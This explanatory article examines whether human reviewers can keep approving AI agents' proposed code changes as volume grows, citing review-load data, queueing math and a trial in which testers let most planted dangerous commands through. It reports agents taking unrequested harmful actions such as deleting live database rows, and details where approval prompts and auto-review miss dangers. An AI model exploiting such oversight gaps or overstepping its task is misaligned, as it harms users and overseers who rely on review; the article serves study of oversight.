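# Whether people can keep approving what AI agents propose as the volume of proposals grows

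## What does it mean for an agent to propose a change rather than apply it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Agents write software, draft documents and operate other programs. Many developers use a propose-first design, in which the agent prepares a change and shows it to a person, and the change takes effect only after that person approves it. In an apply-first design, the agent's work takes effect at once and people check or undo it afterwards. The weakness of propose-first is that a company can start more agents far more easily than it can find more people able to judge their work. Programmers have the longest experience with this arrangement, because they were reviewing one another's changes decades before agents existed.

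*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a decision by the developer, separate from capability, so even a very capable agent may have to wait for approval. An agent that scores well on every benchmark still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper defines five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent whose user is an approver is therefore at the second-highest level, just below agents whose users only observe.

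### The life of a change

Suppose an online shop's discount codes expire a day early, so a code that should work through 30 June fails that day. A developer describes the fault in the project's task list and assigns it to an agent such as Copilot cloud agent from GitHub, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in its own temporary environment, where it can explore the code, edit it and run automated tests. It makes its edits on a branch, a separate version of the code, so the shared version doesn't change. Here, it finds the comparison that treats the last day as expired, replaces one line, and adds a test that tries a code on its final day.

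The result appears as a diff, which shows what the change adds and removes. According to GitHub, the developer can read the diff and have the agent try again before asking it to open a pull request, the formal proposal to merge the change into the shared code. (Engineers at Meta call the whole proposal a diff and call merging it landing.) GitHub's *About pull requests* states, "Instead of merging work directly, you propose it." Each pull request has a page with the description, the diff, the discussion, the results of automated checks, and a box listing anything still preventing a merge.

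The automated checks typically build the program, run its tests and scan for security faults. By default, many of them do not run on Copilot's pull requests until a person looks over the change and clicks a button, because the scripts that run them can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* notes that a project can switch this precaution off.

Then a reviewer reads the diff, comments on particular lines, asks the agent for corrections or makes them directly, and approves or declines the change. Where a project requires approvals, they must come from someone other than the developer who gave Copilot the task. Apache Ambari's *How to Commit*, the rulebook of an open-source project for managing server clusters, also bars authors from approving their own work. It warns that "a green check is evidence, not a substitute for technical review." In the discount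 code example, a passing test shows that the code now works on 30 June, but not whether 30 June should end at midnight in the shop's time zone or the customer's. The agent chose one when it wrote the line and made the same choice in the test, so the test would pass even if that choice was wrong.

Software can block a proposed change from being merged until it is approved. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes the common settings, which keep the merge button disabled until at least one other collaborator has approved the change and every required check has passed. Only some projects have such rules. Without them, review is optional, and anyone with the right to merge a pull request can do so without reading it. After the merge, colleagues build on the new code, and in companies that release continuously it may reach customers soon afterwards.

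### Actions, plans and finished changes

With a pull request, a person reviews finished work, but agents can also stop for approval much earlier. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network and shows the user an approval prompt, a request to allow that one action. In plan mode, it reads files and writes a plan, and in ordinary configurations it cannot edit the source code until the user accepts the plan.

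An approval prompt lets a reviewer stop a deletion before it happens, but a single command seldom shows whether the whole task is going the right way. A plan is short and states the intention in plain words. If the shop's developer had read "treat codes as valid until midnight, shop time," the time-zone question would have come up before the agent wrote any code. A sound plan can still lead to faulty code. The finished change gives the most evidence but takes the longest to read, and the agent has already run its commands by then. That matters less if they ran in a temporary environment, as with Copilot.

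One approval can also take the place of all the later ones. When users accept a plan in Claude Code, they choose between approving each later edit by hand and switching to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in their place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the older default, a prompt for every file write and every command, as purposefully conservative. In current versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless the user or organisation chooses otherwise or a technical limit prevents it. Anthropic cautions that the mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. By default, then, a model instead of a person now handles routine approval of single actions in this tool, while a project's rules for pull requests stay the same.

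### Silence as refusal, silence as consent

Programmers argued over propose-first and apply-first long before agents arrived. The Apache Software Foundation, which houses many open-source projects, defines both policies in its *ASF Glossary*. Under Review-Then-Commit, a change needs at least three votes in favour and no veto before it enters the code. Under Commit-Then-Review, developers make changes at will, but a colleague can later veto a change and force its removal. The glossary recommends Commit-Then-Review for rapid prototyping but notes that it may let more bugs through.

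Commit-Then-Review relies on what Apache calls lazy consensus, which treats a lack of objections as agreement. Under propose-first, a change that nobody examines stays out. If reviewers fall behind, the waiting changes form a queue that everyone can see, and people get annoyed enough to deal with it. Under apply-first, the unread code is already in use, and there is no queue to alert anyone to it.

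An agent can both apply and propose changes within one task. In Claude Code's accept-edits mode, the agent changes files on the developer's machine without asking, and the developer looks at the diff afterwards. If the developer then opens a pull request, the same edits wait for approval before they enter the shared code. Whether the agent proposes or applies a change therefore depends on whether one means a change to the developer's own files, the shared code, or the service that customers use.

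### What review is for

Organised review began at IBM in 1976, when Michael Fagan introduced inspections, which were meetings with fixed roles, checklists and a rule that held back each item until somebody had verified the corrections. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace how review became lighter. Researchers found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone, and open-source projects exchanged comments by email instead of meeting. The pull request, which GitHub made popular after 2008, continues that lighter style.

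Fagan's aim was to find defects, and that remains the usual justification for code review. But research at Microsoft, which Monperrus (2026) discusses in *The End of Code Review*, found that comments on style, small improvements and questions about intent outnumber reports of deep faults. The questions about intent suggest that review also serves to check that the change is what somebody wanted. A test cannot do this alone if it rests on the same misreading of the request as the code.

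Review also helps teams share knowledge of their architecture and helps junior engineers learn how experienced ones think, according to Houck (2026) in *What are code reviews even for?*. Finally, it makes the person who approves a change responsible for it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes one practitioner as saying, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." People who feel accountable for a decision also verify more and defer less to automation, according to experimental evidence from 1996 cited by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

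All this matters more when an agent writes the change. A human author has normally understood a change before submitting it and can explain it, but the reviewer of an agent's change may be the first person to understand it, and has to work out the reasons for it from the code.

Monperrus draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts and argues for ending mandatory review. The paper lists four goals of review (defects, style, knowledge transfer and team awareness) and argues that agents can now serve each of them faster and more cheaply, for example by writing an explanation of every change at merge time. It synthesises earlier studies and adds no experiment. The argument is stronger on defects than on knowledge, because an explanation spreads knowledge only if somebody reads it, and Monperrus grants that teams would need other occasions for informal exchange. The proposal still leaves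 people responsible for the most important decisions, since it keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable.

### When an approval is real oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk, and judges its effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely or less severe. A recorded approval does not meet that standard by itself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) says the overseer needs power to affect the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In practice, someone reviewing a proposed change has to look at it, understand enough to judge it, and be able to refuse it before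 it does harm.

Reviewing proposals takes sustained attention, which Sterz and colleagues class as part of self-control. Their example is a job supervising driverless vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. A crowded review queue gives people too much to look at, but may lead to the same inattention. In the theory that Agarwal and colleagues built from blog posts and Reddit threads, a heavier load makes reviewers read less deeply and wears down their willingness to do the job well. The extreme case is approval fatigue, the habit of approving without looking. The theory describes what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as a set of claims for others to test. It also overrepresents people with strong opinions about AI tools, since those are the people who post.

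Sterz and colleagues require only that a reviewer understand enough to recognise the risk and know what to do about it. More proposals leave less time to gain that understanding, and the practitioners in Agarwal's sample add that agents' code often looks clean and idiomatic, which lowers a reader's guard. The damage can accumulate, because each change a reviewer skims leaves them with a poorer understanding of the system that the next change has to fit into. A reviewer who cannot follow the discount fix may still notice that it has altered the payment system and refuse it on that ground, so Bodkin and colleagues go a little too far in calling approval without comprehension "meaningless." But such a reviewer can catch only problems that are visible without understanding the code.

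Refusal seems the safest of the three, since a disabled merge button blocks a change even when reviewers are tired. But Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options," controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. A high volume of proposals can make a working control less effective by making it harder to use. Monperrus expects the review queue to become the main limit on how fast a company delivers software, and review to become a formality under time pressure. Refusals can also add to the queue. GitHub caps a Copilot session at 59 minutes, so a corrected version can be back for review within the hour. Teams that tire of waiting may move the check to after the merge, when a refusal can come too late. In AI research, according to Bodkin and colleagues, a flaw that gets into a trained model may require retraining and may never be detected. A reviewer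 who checks changes after the merge is responsible for harm without having the power to prevent it, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

### Scalable oversight

In AI safety, scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that supervision can fall short because an agent acts faster than people can review or because its work lies outside their expertise. Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions that stress different obstacles. The older one, from 2016, is about training a model with a limited amount of human supervision. The other, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), is about supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at the task. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about code review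 at OpenAI, Trębacz says the goal is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

A review queue can fill up even when each change is easy to understand. Any competent developer could understand the discount fix in a few minutes. But a team with *H* hours for review and *N* changes has an average of *H*/*N* hours for each, and agents raise *N* without adding to *H*. The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* describes this as a per-action oversight budget. Bodkin and colleagues think that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before agents produce work that experts cannot understand. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar point about very powerful models. Even if people, with help, could judge any single action, judging all of them would cost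 too much, so developers hand part of the task to cheaper AI judges, which are less accurate and usually weaker than the systems they oversee. Full review queues are easier to study than work that no expert can follow, because many of the bugs that reviewers miss come to light later, and a team can then check the pull request to see who approved it.

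## How many changes do agents produce, and how many can people read?

Several software companies have published how many changes they handle, and those numbers rose very quickly in 2026. How fast people can read changes is harder to determine, and the best-known measurements were made before coding agents existed.

### How fast the volume is growing

In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had merged about 2,500 changes a day on average in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. However, the September figure appears to be close to a record. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart of daily merges, which reaches about 17,000 on weekdays in early September and peaks at 30,401 on 9 September. On ordinary weekdays,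 merges therefore grew roughly six or seven times since May, rather than twelve.

Anthropic's engineers replaced Git, the standard system for storing versions of code, because it could not handle the load. They report that "every bottleneck we remove immediately leads to a further increase" in code. If the same is true of review, a company that doubles its review capacity may soon have twice as many changes to review and a queue as long as before.

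Growth elsewhere is slower but still large. *10,000 PRs a month is easy*, from the analytics software company PostHog, reports that the company's pull requests rose from 1,441 in January to 4,725 in June, while its number of engineers grew by only 10%. Pull requests per engineer therefore roughly tripled in five months.

At Meta, the changes are also getting longer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that lines of code per human-merged change rose 105.9% in a year, while changes per developer rose 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the rise in changes per developer to agents. If both averages describe the same work, each developer now submits about three times as many lines as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.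 Adams and colleagues cite these figures as the reason for building a system that merges some low-risk changes without a human reader.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief decided in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. The added pull requests were larger than before, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of it. The load on each reviewer doubled, and within months automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. The company did not hand out the tools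 at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Counts of merged changes can also understate how much there is to read, because reviewers spend time on changes they reject. LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that 84.4% of pull requests written without AI were merged within 30 days, compared with 32.7% of AI pull requests. At that rate, a team opens about three AI pull requests for every one it merges. Some of the others may be skimmed or never read, but someone still has to decide what to do with them.

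### How much one person can read

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so nobody had to plan for review capacity. People read no faster now, but an agent can write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

The usual figures for careful reading come from studies of human-written code. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen, 2006) drew on about 2,500 reviews at Cisco and advised reviewers to stay below 300 to 500 lines an hour and stop after 60 to 90 minutes, because they found fewer defects beyond those limits. Cohen's company sold a code review tool. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) used records from a training course and supported a slower limit of 200 lines an hour. Even at that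 speed, code reviews caught only a little over half of the defects. The programmers in the course were checking their own work, so a reviewer who has never seen an agent's code would probably need longer.

Reviewing code is a small part of most developers' jobs. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) found that developers at Google spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on it, or about 38 minutes per working day. Half of the changes there touched 24 lines or fewer, and reviewing 24 lines takes about seven minutes at 200 lines an hour. Developers probably spend more time on review now. A 2026 survey by the outsourcing company BairesDev found that 67% of developers spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

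### How many reviewers 30,000 changes would need

Suppose a person spends 15 minutes reading each change, which is enough time for 50 lines at 200 lines an hour. Reading 30,000 changes a day would then take 7,500 hours. If each reviewer read for two hours a day, the company would need 3,750 reviewers. In May, when Anthropic merged 2,500 changes a day, it would have needed 313 reviewers under the same assumptions.

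| Changes a day | Hours of reading | Reviewers at 2 hours a day | Reviewers at 38 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (average in May) | 625 | 313 | about 980 |
| 17,000 (weekdays in early September) | 4,250 | 2,125 | about 6,600 |
| 30,000 (near the September peak) | 7,500 | 3,750 | about 11,700 |

The last column uses the Google average from 2018, and two hours a day is about three times that. The total also depends on how long the changes are. If most are tiny and take five minutes each, the company needs 1,250 people reviewing for two hours a day to cover 30,000 changes. If they average 200 lines and take an hour each, it needs 15,000 people. Some changes may be copies of one mechanical edit, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears, and a person could approve those as a group.

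None of these adjustments changes the rate of growth. However many reviewers a company needed in May, it needs twelve times as many to handle twelve times as many changes of the same kind. If the 313 people from May had to review 30,000 changes in their two hours a day, they would have 75 seconds for each.

New reviewers also cannot start right away, because they need to know the surrounding code to review a change well. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that in data from the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms had picked reviewers at random. Woodruff concludes that the limit is how many people understand each part of a system, which a company cannot quickly increase. One junior engineer the economists interviewed worked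 on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and got a review about once a week. Hiring more engineers would not have shortened that wait until one of them knew the project well enough to approve changes.

### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

A team of five reviewers who each give two hours a day and spend 15 minutes on a change can review 40 changes a day. If agents submit 50 a day, ten are left over each day, and after 20 working days 200 changes are waiting. A change that joins the back of that queue waits five working days for review, and the wait keeps growing while agents submit 50 a day.

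The team can stop the backlog from growing by spending 12 minutes on each change instead of 15, but every change then gets a fifth less attention. If arrivals rise to 100 a day, each change gets six minutes. If reviewing time is fixed, either the backlog grows without limit or each review becomes shallower. A team that reads faster still approves every change on time, so its records look the same as before.

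A manager could also limit how many changes agents may submit, or close old ones unread. Both keep the queue manageable without weakening review, but the company loses some of the output it bought the agents for.

Waiting times rise well before a team reaches its limit, because changes arrive in bursts. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where arrivals and reading times vary at random, the average time from submission to the end of review is 1/(*μ* − *λ*). *μ* is the number of changes the team can review in a day and *λ* is the number that arrive. With a capacity of 40, the average is a tenth of a working day when 30 changes arrive, a quarter when 36 arrive and a full day when 39 arrive. A 20% increase, from 30 changes to 36, makes the delay two and a half times as long. Review can therefore become a team's main source of delay while the team still has some capacity left.

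### Evidence from 655 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how coding agents affect the whole path from writing code to finishing work. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The 14 November 2026 version covers 445 million events, such as code submissions and calendar entries, from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

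The study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts them in March and a similar one in September. Until September, the second firm shows roughly what would have happened at the first without agents. If pull requests rise by 40% at the first and 5% at the second over that period, the estimated effect of agents is the difference, 35 percentage points. The method fails if early adopters were already about to grow faster. Chen and Stratton reply that the adoption date depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and trials take, which varies between firms for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. That is plausible, though a firm that wants to expand quickly might also speed up its legal approval.

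In the November results that Woodruff sets out, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7% after firms adopted agents. Resolved issues (tasks marked as finished in Jira, a program for tracking work) rose by only 13.7%, and Chen and Stratton call even that result borderline. The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, reviews took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change. Firms also reallocated labour, putting an estimated 22.7% less into coding and 43.4% more into review.

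The estimate for finished work is higher than in the 4 August version, which used data up to March from 718 firms. In that version, agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but resolved issues did not increase significantly, and the estimates ruled out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12%. The estimate may have grown because the newer data include five more months in which agents improved and firms got used to them, but the set of firms also differs. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code.

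Another group of economists, Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found an even wider gap. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, agents that work on their own raised the amount of code developers wrote by 741%, but raised pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. The economists suggest that the later steps limit the gain because they still depend on human effort.

Review may not be the only thing limiting firms' output. Jellyfish, commenting on a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's paper, pointed out that teams also wait for requirements, design decisions and testing, and that many firms gave AI low-risk maintenance work instead of new features. These factors could explain why finished work lags behind code, but they would not make an engineer wait 56% longer for an approval, and that longer wait is the best evidence in the paper that review itself is short of capacity.

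### Too many changes or worse drafts?

Reviews could be taking longer because there are more changes or because each change needs more correction. Adding reviewers would help a manager with the first problem, but the second calls for better work from the agents, or for authors to check an agent's output before passing it on.

Comments per change rose by more than a third. Higher volume alone would make changes wait longer for a reviewer, but it would not give reviewers more to say about each one. Length does not explain the rise either, because lines grew only slightly faster than pull requests, making the average pull request about 6% longer (1.44/1.357 ≈ 1.06). Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while size stayed flat.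 It concludes that the drafts got worse.

But reviewers may also have become stricter and asked for more corrections to the same draft. Pipeline Mag notes that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, and Woodruff mentions an engineer whose company now requires a senior colleague to approve all AI-generated code, after AI-written changes caused outages. AI review tools, which 79.1% of the firms had adopted, may also have added some of the comments, although people still wrote most of them.

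Most of the extra review work seems to have come from the larger number of changes. Review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, so labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, though this figure is rough because it divides one estimate by another. The 58.5% increase in the length of a review is probably an increase in elapsed time, much of which a reviewer may spend on other things while the author makes corrections.

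Poor drafts also add to the volume, because a rejected change usually comes back. If reviewers return a share *r* of submissions each time, each change needs an average of 1/(1 − *r*) reviews before it passes. That is 1.25 reviews if they return 20% and 1.67 if they return 40%, so this doubling gives reviewers a third more work even if agents start no new tasks. Chen and Stratton's model includes both the number of changes and the quality of drafts, and the evidence supports that. The number of changes explains most of the added labour, and poorer drafts are the most likely reason for the extra comments.

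Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams were turning review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew that claim after reading the paper's November version. The firms in the paper responded to the extra load by reviewing more, and bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. Woodruff thinks this suggests that reviewers are catching the additional faults. It could also be that agents' code is no buggier than people's, or that nobody has noticed the bugs yet. Woodruff adds that firms that pay to measure their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

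Maintaining this level of care limits how much software gets produced. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Woodruff expects executives to notice the difference and worries that they will demand faster approvals, which a team can deliver by making changes easier to understand or by approving them without trying to.

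### Reviews that cover everything but go less deep

Some teams seem to be reading less carefully. Larger changes normally take longer to review, but in LinearB's data, pull requests written with AI assistance were among the largest and got through review in 3.2 hours, about a quarter less than the 4.2 hours for unassisted work. The two groups may contain different kinds of change, so the shorter reviews were not necessarily worse.

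In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents began contributing there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews by 228 developers in repositories without agent activity changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the shift to wider changes in software development rather than to agents. This weakens the claim that working with agents makes people careless, but teams that adopt agents now still start from a lower standard of review than they would have a few years ago.

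A November 2026 survey suggests how a team can keep reviewing everything while understanding less of it. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sponsored it, sells an AI code reviewer and benefits if companies believe that people cannot keep up. Kerner reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had become larger. Reviews had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%.

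These answers agree with Chen and Stratton's measurements, so they carry more weight than a vendor's survey would alone. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of the code without following every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

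An earlier LeadDev report found that 57% of organisations required a person to review all AI-generated code. Such a rule does not give reviewers more time. The five reviewers in the example could still approve all 100 changes a day by spending six minutes on each, but at 200 lines an hour, they could read only 20 lines in that time.

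## Do people who approve many proposals still catch the dangerous ones?

Anthropic tested in 2026 whether reviewers who skim proposals still stop the few that could cause serious damage. The test used the smallest kind of proposal, the approval prompt for a single command, and Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the trial, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text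 on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers with its automated check, auto mode, on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the check blocked 937 (89.0%). The check blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
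|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone would have blocked 89.0% and the person alone 13.6%, so adding the person to the check raises the catch rate only slightly.

The testers were also less likely to block a command when the check had missed it, which is when their review was most needed. They blocked about 15% of the commands that the check caught (137 of 937), but only about 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The most likely explanation is that the commands the check missed also looked more innocent to the testers.

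Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers who had barely begun let through about 83% of dangerous commands.

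The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer might look harder at a command that would delete a week of their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it published the result to justify making auto mode the default. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the exact figures need independent replication.

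A prompt to approve a command also takes only seconds to answer and interrupts someone doing other work, whereas a person who opens a pull request has usually sat down to review it. The trial is therefore direct evidence about approval prompts but only indirect evidence about code review.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

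None of this shows that the check is better than a careful person. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the check as "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The trial suggests that few people answer prompts that carefully.

### What a high approval rate proves

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a careful reviewer could also approve nearly everything. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would have the same 97% approval rate as the real users and would catch, on average, 3% of the dangerous prompts.

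A reviewer can approve nearly every action and still tell safe actions from unsafe ones, if nearly all of them are safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the real actions sent to it, yet denied about 90% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test. A high approval rate is therefore little evidence by itself that people are careless. To find out whether they are, someone has to plant dangerous requests and count how many get through, as Anthropic did.

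Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they are evidently willing to refuse an agent. Plans also appear less often than command prompts, so they may get more attention. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure shows that people engage with plans but doesn't establish that they notice dangerous ones.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned on the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass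 mode.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let the coding agent Codex run any command beginning with "python." One configuration file gave standing permission to start another Codex session with the safeguards off.

Such shortcuts turn up in accident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds automatic approval in 80 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything inside that script. Even a user who read the prompt closely would not know what the script does without opening the file.

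Developers describe themselves as more careful than the trial suggests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

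In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. That would be a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if people notice which kind of request they are reviewing. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that should have stood out.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People have done much better in experiments where dangerous requests were common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one unsafe request, an agent asks to send a file to an auditor the user has approved, but the file contains raw invoice rows the user had said not to share. Volunteers blocked 45% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 75.8% when the interface repeated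 the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps.

Most of that gain came from giving people more information. A plain log with the same facts in time order got them to 67.5%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But with the better interface, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people refused 14.2% of the harmless requests instead of 8.3%.

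In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people from outside the software industry who supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

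| Experiment | Share of requests that were dangerous or unwanted | Share of those that people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% |

The experiments differ in other ways. Yan counted a phone call to the airport as overreach, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it, perhaps because they saw no harm in it. Anthropic's commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch. But its testers were busy with a coding task, while participants in the other two experiments only had to judge requests. The distraction and the rarity of dangerous commands probably both lowered the testers' catch rate.

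People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it for decades, mostly by asking people to find a target in a picture. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that experimenters have raised miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40% just by making targets rarer. In a simulated baggage check cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

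People don't always miss more targets when targets are rarer. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such increase, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy to show one. Reading a command also differs from searching a picture, so these experiments support an explanation of Anthropic's result but don't prove it.

The main cause, according to Caruso and colleagues, is a shift in how much evidence people demand before they report a target. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object changes much less. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, shows why the shift is partly reasonable. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous and *L* the strength of the evidence in a particular prompt, meaning how many times likelier that prompt would be if the command were dangerous than if it were safe.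 A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should refuse when

*L* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a needless refusal/cost of a missed danger).

If half of all prompts are dangerous, and missing a danger is as bad as refusing needlessly, a refusal is justified whenever the evidence is more likely to appear in a dangerous prompt than in a safe one. If only one in 1,000 prompts is dangerous, the evidence has to be more than 999 times as likely to appear in a dangerous prompt. But if missing a danger is also 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, that threshold drops back to about 1. A reviewer who relaxes because dangerous prompts are rare may therefore be overlooking how much harm a missed one can do.

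Feedback can strengthen the habit. In a road-hazard experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, people missed hazards more often when hazards were rare, but only if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. A developer gets similar feedback when they approve a command and nothing goes wrong. After several hundred such approvals, they have strong evidence that the next command will be safe too.

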